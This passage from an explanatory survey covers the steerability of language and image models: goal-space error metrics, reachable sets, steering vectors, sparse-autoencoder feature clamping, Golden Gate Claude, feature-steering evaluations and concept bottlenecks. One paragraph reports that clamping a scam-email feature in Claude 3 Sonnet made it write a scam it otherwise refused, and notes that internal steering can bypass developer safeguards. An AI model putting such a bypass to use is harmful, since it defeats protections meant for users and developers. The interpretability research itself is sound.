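- The arrow from output to goal is (0.1, −0.3), so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32.
- The user asked for a change of 0.4 in reading difficulty and the output is 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
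- The unwanted change in length is 0.3. The text moved by (0.3, 0.3), a distance of about 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42 ≈ 0.71.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes, here 45 degrees. It measures the direction of a change, not its size. If the model had only made the text very slightly longer, ending at (0.2, 0.52), the orthogonality would be 1, the highest possible value, even though the side effect would be hard to notice. One therefore has to read orthogonality together with the steering error.

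Chang and colleagues tested language models on four attributes of text: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They computed each with a fixed formula, so no model had to act as judge. Each request named three of the attributes, and the model was supposed to leave the fourth unchanged. The prompts used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and the researchers scored the outputs in equally coarse steps to avoid penalising a model for the vagueness of those words. They made 2,048 requests by pairing each of 64 texts with 32 goals.

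The researchers spread these requests evenly over the goal-space. Real users often ask for longer, more formal text but rarely for shorter, more formal text. A test based on how often users make each request would include few unusual combinations, so a model could score well without handling them.

Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the Llama comparison, had a median steering error of 0.452, equivalent to being off by 0.226 on each of the four axes. Choosing the level of each attribute at random would give 0.770. Larger models were better at getting the amount right, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion-weight version, but they hardly reduced side effects. Llama-3.3-70B had the best median orthogonality of any model on a single try, at 0.718. This corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the typical rewrite went about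 as far off course as the one in the worked example. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

Many of the side effects were systematic. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B also made it more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when the request was to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it was to move them in opposite directions.

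Chang and colleagues count every change that the user did not ask for as an error. This rule is harsh for attributes that normally go together. Difficult prose is usually more formal, so someone who asks for harder text may also expect it to be more formal. But this objection does not apply when a user explicitly asks for text that is harder to read and *less* formal. Such text is possible under the formulas, because they measure reading difficulty by the length of words and sentences, and formality by the parts of speech.

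### Three attempts to reduce the errors

Chang and colleagues first tried better prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, they added specific instructions on how to make the change and removed the request to leave everything else alone. This reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Some prompts also reduced side effects a little, but under every strategy orthogonality stayed much closer to 1 than to 0.

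They then let the model write several replies and kept the one with the lowest steering error (best-of-*N* sampling). With four replies, Llama-3.1-8B had a median error of 0.404, better than the much stronger GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one. The small model could therefore produce better rewrites than it usually did, which again points to a steerability gap. But doubling the number of replies never lowered the median error by more than 0.031. The method also requires a program that can measure the goal, which people don't have when they want a letter to sound warmer.

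Finally, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding low steering error. This experiment had only two axes, reading difficulty and formality, and each training request changed one of them. The mean steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, below the 0.210 that the original model reached with the best of 128 replies. These figures are averages for an easier task, so they are not comparable with the medians above.

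Nearly all of this improvement was in how closely the amount of change matched the request. Mean miscalibration fell from 0.986 to 0.294, while mean orthogonality was 0.147 before training and 0.160 after it. The orthogonality comparison slightly favors the original model, which returned 13% of the texts unchanged and therefore without side effects. The trained model no longer did this. When the researchers rewarded only low orthogonality, its mean fell to 0.025, but miscalibration rose to 1.463, which is worse than the 1 that would result from leaving every text unchanged.

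Chang and colleagues also see progress in how the trained model handled requests to change both attributes. Before training, mean orthogonality was 0.114 higher for requests to move the attributes in opposite directions than for requests to move them in the same direction. After training, the difference was only 0.005, which they interpret as more independent control of the two attributes. But the difference shrank mainly because results got worse for the same-direction requests, which had been easier. Their mean orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the mean for opposite-direction requests barely changed, from 0.330 to 0.317.

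### Reachable and controllable outputs

Both of these studies measure how people or prompts perform on average. *GENCTRL* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) instead examines which results are possible. It adapts two definitions from control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep machines such as aircraft on course, and treats a conversation as a process that the user can correct at every turn.

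The reachable set for a given opening is the set of all results that some sequence of inputs can produce within a given number of turns. Suppose a user asks for a string of 5 characters. The model writes 8 characters, then 4 after a correction, then 5 after another correction. The length 5 is therefore in the reachable set for that opening.

A user also needs control to work however the conversation began, so the controllable set contains only the results reachable from every opening. Cheng and colleagues also use a looser version that allows some exceptions. For example, if a string of 8 characters is reachable from three of four possible openings, then length 8 belongs to the controllable set that allows failure for a quarter of openings.

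Nobody can try every conversation, so the researchers estimate these sets from a sample. For an attribute such as formality, they divide the scale into *N* intervals. If a random conversation ends in a certain interval with probability *p*, then *m* conversations all miss that interval with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ. The probability of missing at least one of *N* such intervals is at most

*N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ

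With 10 intervals and *p* = 5%, this falls below 5% at 104 conversations. If none of those conversations reaches an interval, the chosen inputs probably reach it less than 5% of the time. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it does depend on the inputs, and an unusual prompt that nobody included might still reach the interval.

In the main test, three language models with 3 to 4 billion weights had to write texts at a requested level of formality between 0 and 1. If a model missed, it received the requested score and the score of its last text as feedback. The researchers ran 204 conversations from each of 61 openings. When the prompt contained no examples, no model could reach the full range within five turns. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range and SmolLM3-3B covered 57% of it. Even with this helpful feedback, the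 models often overshot.

A model may be able to reach every level and still not deliver the one the user asked for, so Cheng and colleagues also measure calibration, the match between request and result. On the formality task, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09 with examples. Without examples, even the larger Qwen3-14B was off by about 0.25 on average, compared with a third for random levels of formality.

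The results varied greatly by task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing strings of a requested length. When image models were asked to draw between 0 and 20 objects of one kind, the most accurate, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects. The image models were worse at putting an object in a requested part of the picture, and they could not reliably produce a requested colour saturation. Cheng and colleagues conclude that one has to test control separately for each task, and their guarantees do not carry over to other prompts or ways of measuring.

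These experiments used prompts, but the definitions apply to any kind of control, including interventions. The reachable set may change with the control. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves, under what it calls practical assumptions, that almost surely no prompt can reproduce the hidden states that steering creates. This supports treating prompting and steering separately, although different hidden states can still lead to the same text.

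### Steerability as response to a steering vector

Researchers who work on steering vectors often use a narrower definition, which Tan and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how to calculate it. Researchers add the steering vector at several strengths. At each strength, they measure the average difference between the logit of an answer that shows the desired behaviour and the logit of an answer that does not. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits these averages as the strength changes.

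In the letter-opening example, a vector added at strength 2 raised the logit of "Dear" from 1 to 3 and left that of "Hi" at 2. The logit of "Dear" minus that of "Hi" rose from −1 to +1 over 2 units of strength, a slope of 1.

An average slope can hide texts on which the vector has the opposite effect, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also measures the share of cases in which steering makes the desired answer less likely. Neither number shows whether the output reached the level the user wanted, or what else changed. The slope is also undefined for an ordinary prompt, which has no strength to vary, so it can be used to compare steering vectors with each other but not with prompting.

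### Five requirements

Taken together, the definitions suggest five things that a person needs from a steerable model.

The first requirement is **reach**. The person must be able to obtain the desired output with the controls they have, whatever state the model starts from. Without this requirement, the model with only a single picture of a cat would rank first in every comparison.

The model should also make the change in the **right amount**, which is a known weakness of prompting image models. In tests of a method that adjusts a model's internal activity, *HyperTransport* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.89 between the chosen setting and the strength of a style in the picture, compared with at most 0.37 for prompting. A high rank correlation means that a higher setting reliably gives more of the style, but not that a setting of 0.5 gives half of it.

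Steering should have **no side effects**, but deciding what counts as one is difficult. Chang and colleagues can detect changes only on the axes they measure, so a rewrite that keeps its length and formality but gets a fact wrong would score perfectly in their goal-space.

**Predictability** means that a person can tell in advance what a control will do. A control can be predictable without being accurate, since someone who knows that a model always overshoots by 0.2 can ask for 0.2 less. The experiment with blind rewriting suggests that users of image models often can't predict what a control will do. None of the studies used the most direct test, which would be to ask participants to predict a result before they saw it.

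Finally, people usually want several things at once, so controls should work as well **in combination** as they do alone. Chang and colleagues run a simple test of this with two attributes by requesting harder but less formal text. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes, which makes tests with many simultaneous requirements harder to build.

None of the five requires a variable inside the model. A good human copy editor meets all of them to a high degree, although no author can read or set the activity of the editor's neurons. Experiments can test whether a language model needs named internal variables to do the same, and prompting may be enough. Defining steerability as the slope of the response to a steering vector would make internal control necessary by definition, so no experiment could show that it is unnecessary.

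### Who does the steering

Whether a model has a steerability gap depends on who is trying to steer it. If a shop limits its chatbot to questions about orders, and the chatbot therefore declines to write a poem for a customer, the shop has succeeded in steering the model and the customer has failed. A single score for the model would have to count that refusal as either a success or a failure.

AI companies make this choice explicitly. Anthropic's Claude models have to weigh the wishes of three "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the models, and the end users. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a similar order of priority, with OpenAI's own instructions first, followed by those of businesses that build on its models, then those of users.

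Within these limits, the goal in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to let people customise the assistant as much as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a user who wants to be insulted in jest can generally override the default against abuse, but no user or business can override the rule against helping to build a bomb. When a model refuses to help build a bomb, the user's steerability gap is intentional, and closing it would make the model more dangerous.

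People also differ in the controls they have. Anyone can write a prompt, but only someone with access to the running model can change its hidden states or latent variables. An internal variable therefore makes a model more steerable for its users only if the company that runs the model lets them set it. Vafa and colleagues tested prompting on commercial models through the companies' public interfaces, but these didn't let them alter latent variables, so they tested the suggested images only on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

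## How do you find and change a variable inside a finished model?

Even someone with full access to a model has to find the numbers that correspond to a concept, such as formal tone, before changing them. Post-hoc methods search for such variables after training. One common method compares the average hidden states of texts with and without a concept. Another trains a sparse autoencoder, whose features people can then label. Both assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states.

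### Concepts as directions

One can treat a hidden state as a point in a space with one axis for each number. A direction is then a fixed proportion in which the numbers change. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent many concepts as such directions. The idea has a precedent in word embeddings, where the step from "man" to "king" is close to the step from "woman" to "queen". As a formula, the hypothesis is that a hidden state is roughly a weighted sum:

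*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d*ᵢ is the direction of one concept, and *a*ᵢ is the amount of that concept in the current text. Reading a concept means estimating its amount, and steering means changing that amount. Under superposition the directions overlap, so changing one amount also shifts the readings of other concepts.

The hypothesis probably does not hold for every concept. Days of the week, for example, form a cycle, and a straight line from Monday through Sunday does not return to Monday. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) base *Scaling Monosemanticity* on the hypothesis but consider it quite plausible that some concepts occupy curved or higher-dimensional regions. Without any requirement of straight lines, however, a flexible enough mapping can match hidden states to almost any concept, and the claim that a model represents the concept then means very little.

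Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering needs only the weaker assumption that the structure is approximately linear where people intervene. Researchers can test this assumption separately for each concept by adding its direction and looking at the output.

### Difference-in-means

Suppose a model whose hidden states each have two numbers has to choose between word A and the more formal word B. The output rows are (1, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B, and the current hidden state is (1, 0). The logits are 1 for A and 0 for B, so B has probability 1/(1 + *e*) ≈ 0.27.

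To find a direction for formality, one runs the model on example texts and records a hidden state for each, always at the same layer. Say that two formal texts give (0, 1) and (2, 1), and two informal ones give (−1, 0) and (3, 0). The formal average is (1, 1) and the informal average is (1, 0). The steering vector is the difference between them:

*v* = (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The first number varies between the texts for reasons unrelated to formality, and averaging cancels this variation. While the model writes, software then replaces each hidden state *h* at the chosen layer with

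*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α is the steering strength. With α = 1, the hidden state becomes (1, 1) and the logits become 1 and 2, which raises the probability of B from 0.27 to 0.73. At a strength of 0.5 the probability is 0.50, at 1.5 it is 0.88, and at 2 it is 0.95. Equal steps in strength therefore have unequal effects on the output, even in a model this simple.

The result also depends on the examples. If the formal texts were all about law, the difference might be (1, 1) instead of (0, 1). Adding it would give the hidden state (2, 1) and make both logits 2, so B's probability would reach only 0.50. In a real model, the text might drift towards legal topics. People who use this method therefore look for pairs of texts that differ in little besides the concept.

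She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, had ChatGPT write 1,500 short scenarios for different emotions. In one meant to evoke anger, someone cuts in line without apologising. In one for sadness, a person finds an old photograph of someone they have lost. Each experiment used 256 pairs of such scenarios and recorded the hidden state at the last token, where the model has processed the whole text. In a variant of the method, they took the direction along which the differences between paired hidden states varied most, instead of averaging those differences. They note that averaging can give similar results.

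Adding a single vector is crude because it shifts the model's hidden states the same way for every text. *Steering Clear* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2024) compared steering vectors with more flexible ways of changing hidden states, using a small artificial task and no language models. Steering vectors usually did better when examples were scarce, but they got worse as the task became more complex.

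### Sparse autoencoders

Difference-in-means can find only concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder reverses the order of work, because it first splits hidden states into many features without labels, and people then work out what the features stand for. For each hidden state *h*, the first half of the network computes how active each feature is:

*f*ᵢ(*h*) = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *h* + *c*ᵢ)

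The second half tries to rebuild the hidden state from the active features:

*ĥ* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*h*) *d*ᵢ

Training sets all the other quantities: the lists *e*ᵢ that detect the features, their directions *d*ᵢ, and the constants *c*ᵢ and *b*. Its aim is to make the following sum small, on average over many hidden states:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*h*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the error in the rebuilt state. The second penalises every active feature, which pushes most activities to exactly zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The rebuilt state is a weighted sum of directions, the form that the linear representation hypothesis predicts. The training objective does not require these directions to match concepts that people recognise.

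Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on hidden states from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, of which about 12 million became active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active at a time on average, and the states rebuilt from them captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals.

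People or another language model label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and also to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It responded more weakly to other landmarks. Whether a label is correct and whether the feature can steer the model are separate questions.

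Steering usually works by clamping, which means holding a feature at a chosen value *c*. Since the autoencoder does not rebuild hidden states perfectly, replacing *h* with *ĥ* would lose information. Templeton and colleagues therefore kept the error *h* − *ĥ* as it was and changed only the one feature. The hidden state then becomes

*h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *f*ᵢ(*h*)) *d*ᵢ

Clamping thus also adds a vector, but the amount it adds depends on how active the feature already is. Suppose the two-word model has a feature with the direction (0, 1) whose activity equals the second number of the hidden state. At (1, 0), clamping the feature to 1 has the same effect as adding (0, 1), and the probability of B again rises to 0.73. If another text gives (1, 0.6), clamping adds only the missing 0.4, and the probability is still 0.73. Adding the full vector would give (1, 1.6) and raise the probability to 0.90.

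In Claude 3 Sonnet, clamping changed the output in ways that matched the features' labels. One feature was active on errors in code. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to three times its highest observed activity, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to a large negative value, the model was given faulty code and produced the result the code would have had without the fault. Clamping a feature for scam emails made the model write one, which it refused to do by default. Internal steering can therefore bypass a developer's safeguards as well as serve a user.

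Templeton and colleagues also tried plain subtraction on the same few examples they had used to find certain features. Most of the resulting vectors did not steer the model as expected, even where clamping the feature did. They caution that this result applies only to very small sets of examples, so it is weak evidence about how difference-in-means performs with hundreds of pairs.

The main drawback of the autoencoder is the amount of computation needed to train it. It is trained only once, and finding a feature for a new purpose may then take only a prompt or two, if the feature exists. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features, and that extracting every feature from every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training the language model.

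### From facial expressions to Golden Gate Claude

People steered models with internal variables long before they used sparse autoencoders. In 2017, after the work on facial expressions in GANs and variational autoencoders, researchers reported a "sentiment neuron" in a language model. Fixing this neuron's value pushed the generated text towards the desired sentiment, as Ostermann and colleagues recount. But most concepts do not have their own neuron. Templeton and colleagues found that for 82% of the features in their smallest autoencoder, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

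The best-known demonstration came in May 2024, when Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) gives some examples. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car eager to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

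Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, and contrasted it with prompting and fine-tuning. The change was precise in that it altered one feature out of millions, but its effect on the output was not, since the bridge came up in most replies, whether or not it was relevant. The intervention is a convincing demonstration that the feature influences the output, but a poor example of steering in the sense of giving people what they want without side effects.

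Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed activity in the experiment where the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They usually had to set features outside their normal range to get interesting results, and they suspect this is because related features, which would normally be active too, were left unchanged. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating one token indefinitely.

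### A test with 29 features

Five months later, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well feature steering works as a practical tool in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, steered each one at nine strengths between −20 and 20, and had the model answer multiple-choice questions. Two tests measured general and medical knowledge, one measured nine kinds of social bias, and other questions asked for opinions on abortion and immigration.

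Steering between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on the knowledge scores. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at extreme settings the model could become unusable. The researchers were surprised that the usable range was the same for all 29 features. If the units match those of the earlier experiments, setting the bridge feature to ten times its maximum was well outside this range.

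Within the usable range, many effects went in the expected direction, but some of the largest were outside the topic named in the feature's label. The table shows the effects of raising a feature from −5 to 5. The changes in political answers appear to be in percentage points.

| Feature | What the test measured | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13% |
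| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |

The anti-abortion feature had a considerable effect on answers about immigration, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. This may be because political positions are associated in the training data, much as reading difficulty and formality tend to rise together. Someone who used the anti-abortion feature to adjust only the model's stance on abortion would also have changed its answers about immigration.

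Raising the gender bias feature made the model more biased, although the feature's name might suggest the opposite. The researchers point out that they chose features by the texts that activate them, which doesn't guarantee a matching effect on the output. A feature that is active when a text discusses gender bias may simply make gender more prominent in the model's answers.

The study also found that raising either a feature for neutrality or one for multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature did not reduce accuracy on the bias test, and at a strength of 5 it lowered the age bias score by 17%.

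These figures cover only 29 of millions of features, and the researchers estimated each answer from only ten samples per question. They also steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered. Some side effects may therefore come from changing how the model read the question, and steering only during the answer might reduce them. Even so, the off-target effects within the usable range are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to adjust features independently.

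### Later ways of building the vector

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found that feature steering lowered general performance, in a different model and for a different behaviour. The trade-off is therefore not limited to Claude 3 Sonnet or to questions about bias.

One response is to choose vectors by their effects instead of by what activates them. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) uses the autoencoder to measure those effects. Its method, SAE-Targeted Steering, compares text from the steered and unsteered models and records which features became more or less active. From many such comparisons, it learns a linear relationship between vectors and their effects, then solves for a vector that raises the desired feature while changing the others as little as possible. This addresses the mismatch that Durmus and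 colleagues found, but it can only avoid side effects for which the autoencoder has a feature.

Persona vectors use difference-in-means again and need no autoencoder. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, explains that the method starts with a description of a character trait, uses it to obtain contrasting hidden states, and subtracts one average from the other. To control flattery, for example, a person only has to describe it, rather than search through millions of features. The same vector can be used for monitoring, by measuring how far the model's hidden states lie in its direction. This makes a persona vector closer to a true control variable, which a person can both read and set, but it doesn't ensure that the vector affects only the intended trait.

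### Some directions appear late in training

A search for a steering vector can also fail because the model hasn't yet developed a usable direction. She et al. studied this with CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-weight language model whose developers published copies saved during training. The researchers briefly fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions, computed vectors for six emotions and added them at a fixed strength. ChatGPT then rated how strongly the replies expressed the emotion.

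Steering for anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. After that, the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust took longer, and control over them was still weak at the end. The model could express anger in response to a prompt before it could be steered with a vector, so the lack of a working steering vector does not mean that the model lacks the concept.

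She and her colleagues attribute the delay to how the hidden states are organised. Before 48% of pretraining, the direction they computed for anger looked like noise. By 68%, it closely matched the hidden states in the upper layers, so states with and without anger were easy to separate along a straight line.

The exact percentages may be somewhat off. ChatGPT rated replies against a steered reply from the fully trained chat model, which counted as a 10, and this may favour later copies. Steering every copy at the same strength may also suit some copies better than others. Multiple-choice tests of reasoning and reading, which need no judge, showed a similar pattern. Steering lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later, though on two of the four tests the improvement appeared only in the final copy. Both models studied were the same size, so it is unclear when directions appear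 in larger ones.

### What the user has to supply

Like any intervention, these methods require access to the model's internals while it runs. For example, users could talk to Golden Gate Claude, but only Anthropic could set the feature that steered it.

Users also need either examples or labels. For difference-in-means, someone has to choose the concept and provide contrasting texts, which a language model can write. With a sparse autoencoder, users can search existing feature labels, but only if someone has trained an autoencoder for that model and its features include the concept they want.

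Researchers choose the layer largely by trial and error. Templeton and colleagues expected to find abstract concepts in the middle of the network, while She and colleagues generally got better results in higher layers. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model. Public autoencoders for seven of its 32 layers contained 19 candidate features, with at least one in each of the seven. Steering eight of them at once worked only slightly better than steering a single feature in layer 15.

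Finally, the user has to find a strength that works, and it differs between models. She and colleagues got the clearest effects at about 10 in one model and 3 in the other, and did not establish why. In Louapre's experiments, the best strength was about twice the feature's highest observed activity, far below the factor of ten that Templeton and colleagues used for the bridge feature. The best strength also varied with the question. At a strength of 8, the Llama model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, but its ideas for starting a business showed no obvious trace of the Eiffel Tower. At 11, the business ideas clearly mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive gibberish.

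## How do you build understandable variables into a model from the start?

All the methods so far begin with a finished model, and they fail if that model has no usable direction for the concept someone wants to control. A developer training a new model can avoid searching for a direction by choosing the concepts in advance, labeling the training data with them, and training the model to compute its output from variables that match the labels. Ismail and colleagues did this with image models, and Madsen and colleagues later did it with the language model Steerling-8B.

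### Labels as an extra input

The older way to use labels is conditional generation, in which the model receives the label as an extra input. In a conditional GAN, for example, the generator receives a 1 for "smiling" or a 0 for "not smiling" along with its random latent vector. The discriminator also receives the label, so it learns to reject a realistic portrait with the wrong expression. After training, the user enters a 1 to request a smile. Variational autoencoders and diffusion models have conditional versions too, and you can think of a text-to-image model as a conditional model whose label is a sentence.

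People can name and set a label such as "smiling", but they can't use it to read the model's state. The label records what the user asked for, so it stays at 1 even if the person in the picture is frowning. The model has no labelled variable that shows whether it is about to draw a smile, so the developer doesn't learn why a request failed.

### A picture computed from concepts

A model with a concept bottleneck predicts the concepts itself and then computes the output from its predictions. Researchers first used the idea in classifiers, where a network might predict the colour of a bird's wings and the length of its bill, then work out the species from such concepts alone. But concepts that identify a bird do not determine every detail of a picture of it, so Ismail and colleagues gave their generative version a separate channel for whatever the labels leave out, which they call unknown concepts.

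Their bottleneck is a layer in the middle of the model. The part before it produces a hidden state *h*. For each concept *i*, the layer computes two short lists of numbers from *h*, called embeddings: *w*ᵢ⁺ stands for the concept being present and *w*ᵢ⁻ for it being absent. A small network looks at both and predicts the probability *ĉ*ᵢ that the concept is present. The layer then mixes the two embeddings in that proportion:

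*w*ᵢ = *ĉ*ᵢ *w*ᵢ⁺ + (1 − *ĉ*ᵢ) *w*ᵢ⁻

It joins the mixtures for all the concepts, and one more embedding for the unknown concepts, into a long list. The rest of the model makes the picture from this list.

A person steers the model by overwriting a concept's predicted probability. Suppose the embeddings for "smiling" are (1, 0) for present and (0, 1) for absent, and the model predicts a smile with probability 0.1. The mixture is then 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0.1, 0.9). If the person resets the probability to 1, the mixture becomes (1, 0), while the embeddings for hair colour, other labelled concepts and the unknown channel stay the same. Resetting it to 0.5 would give (0.5, 0.5), but the output may not show half a smile.

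Training minimises a sum of three losses:

*L* = *L*(task) + α *L*(concept) + β *L*(orthogonality)

The task loss is the usual one for the type of model, such as the error in predicting noise for a diffusion model. The concept loss compares each predicted probability with the label. If a photograph shows a smile, the loss is −log *ĉ*, which is 2.3 for a prediction of 0.1 and 0.1 for a prediction of 0.9. The weights α and β set how much the other two losses count.

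The orthogonality loss is meant to keep the unknown channel from duplicating the labelled concepts. If that channel also recorded that the face is not smiling, resetting the smile to 1 would give the rest of the model contradictory information. The loss measures the angle between each concept's embedding and the unknown one, and is zero when they are at right angles. However, embeddings at right angles can still hold the same information. For example, if *s* is the amount of smile, the embeddings (*s*, 0) and (0, *s*) are at right angles, but both contain *s*.

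Ismail and colleagues removed the three additions one at a time from the GAN version and found that each had helped. The complete model succeeded in 25.6% of attempts to switch on a concept. This fell to 19.9% without the orthogonality loss, 16.5% without the unknown channel, and 11.0% without the concept loss. Removing the unknown channel also made the images much worse. Their Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, rose to 44.1, compared with 8 to 10 for the complete bottleneck models on faces.

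### How often the switches work

To measure the success rate, the researchers first trained classifiers to recognise each concept in real photographs with at least 98% accuracy. For each concept, they then collected 1,000 latent vectors whose generated pictures lacked it according to the classifier. They switched the concept on, generated the pictures again and counted how many now showed it. The table gives the percentages for celebrity portraits. The models were trained on either all 40 concepts in the data set or 8 chosen because each appeared in about half the portraits.

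| Type of model | Best conditional version, 8 concepts | Bottleneck, 8 concepts | Best conditional version, 40 concepts | Bottleneck, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 9.2 | 25.6 | 2.9 | 23.1 |
| Diffusion model | 7.2 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.9 | 16.3 | 5.3 | 15.5 |

The bottleneck did better in every comparison, and its performance dropped little when the number of concepts grew from 8 to 40. The results were less even on pictures of birds, where the bottleneck GAN scored 21.3% against 18.5% for the best conditional GAN, while the bottleneck autoencoder scored 10.7% against 1.2%.

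Even so, switching on a concept worked only about one time in four in the best of these models, and about one time in seven in the diffusion model. The conditional models were also weak baselines. The bottleneck GAN trained without a concept loss scored 11.0%, more than either conditional GAN, even though nothing in its training tied its switches to the labels. So the conditional GANs in this test seem to have made little use of their labels. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that text-to-image models are remarkably good at conditional generation, but did not include one in the comparison.

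The score counts only whether the requested concept appears, so a model that replaced a frowning woman with a smiling man would pass the test for "smiling". Of the five requirements for steerability, the test measures reach. It does not measure side effects or whether the smile is as broad as the user wanted.

The bottleneck did not noticeably harm the pictures. The Fréchet inception distance was 9.1 for a GAN with a bottleneck and 9.0 without, and the differences for the other two types were also small. Developers can also use the bottleneck to check whether a model has learned its concepts. When the researchers trained models on randomly shuffled concept labels, the concept predictions stayed no more accurate than guessing throughout training. The developer of a protein model could use the same check to see whether the model has learned to recognise toxicity at all.

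### Bottlenecks for finished generators

Building a bottleneck in from the start requires labelled training data and a full training run. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, avoid the full run by adding the bottleneck to an already trained generator. They split the generator in two, leave both halves unchanged and train a small autoencoder between them. Its encoder turns the hidden state into scores for the named concepts plus 40 unlabelled numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from these. The generator produces the training pictures, and a separate classifier labels them.

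The autoencoder is also trained to respond to steering. Each training step switches one randomly chosen concept and generates the picture, and a loss penalises the autoencoder if the classifier does not detect the change.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tried intervening on the hidden state directly, instead of changing the concept scores and decoding them. The software searches for a small change to the hidden state that makes the encoder detect the desired concept. This search doesn't use the decoder, so they also trained a version with only the encoder, which they call a concept controller. The table shows how often each method switched on a concept in the test with 8 facial concepts.

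| Method | GAN (%) | Diffusion model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck built in during training | 25.6 | 13.8 |
| Bottleneck added afterwards | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Bottleneck added afterwards, with search | 59.9 | 37.5 |
| Concept controller, with search | 50.8 | 41.8 |

The first row comes from the 2024 paper, because Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce its results with the released code. They also used different classifiers to score the pictures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Human ratings support the classifier scoring. When the added bottleneck was set to produce a smile, raters saw one in 77% of the pictures and the classifier detected one in 66%. For "female", both figures were below 20%, so success depends heavily on the concept.

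Adding the bottleneck also took less time than building it in. For a high-resolution GAN, it took 14 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 50. For a diffusion model, it took 29.5 hours instead of 240. Image quality dropped somewhat, as the Fréchet inception distance of the high-resolution GAN rose from 7.66 to 9.52. With the search, which leaves the original generator in place, the distance was almost unchanged at 7.67.

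Training the autoencoder requires no labelled photographs, but the classifiers behind the best results were trained on labelled data. Replacing them with CLIP, a general model that matches pictures to words, lowered the success rate on the high-resolution GAN from 40% to 21%. Practising interventions raised the rate from under 7% to 21% with CLIP, but added less than two percentage points with the original classifiers.

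The controller's results count against the argument that good steering requires a model to compute its output from named concepts. The controller only reads concepts from the hidden states of an ordinary generator, which does not compute the picture from them. Yet it steered both types of model much better than the built-in bottleneck did in published results. Its disadvantage is that it does not explain how the generator produces the picture. It can report that a hidden state corresponds to a smile, whereas a bottleneck model computes the picture partly from its smile variable.

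*Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues that a single bottleneck layer suits single-pass GANs better than diffusion models, which run the same network many times. Its method, CBDiffuse, therefore builds the concepts into the compressed image that a latent diffusion model denoises, so every denoising step acts on them. The paper reports better steering than earlier methods on images of faces and birds.

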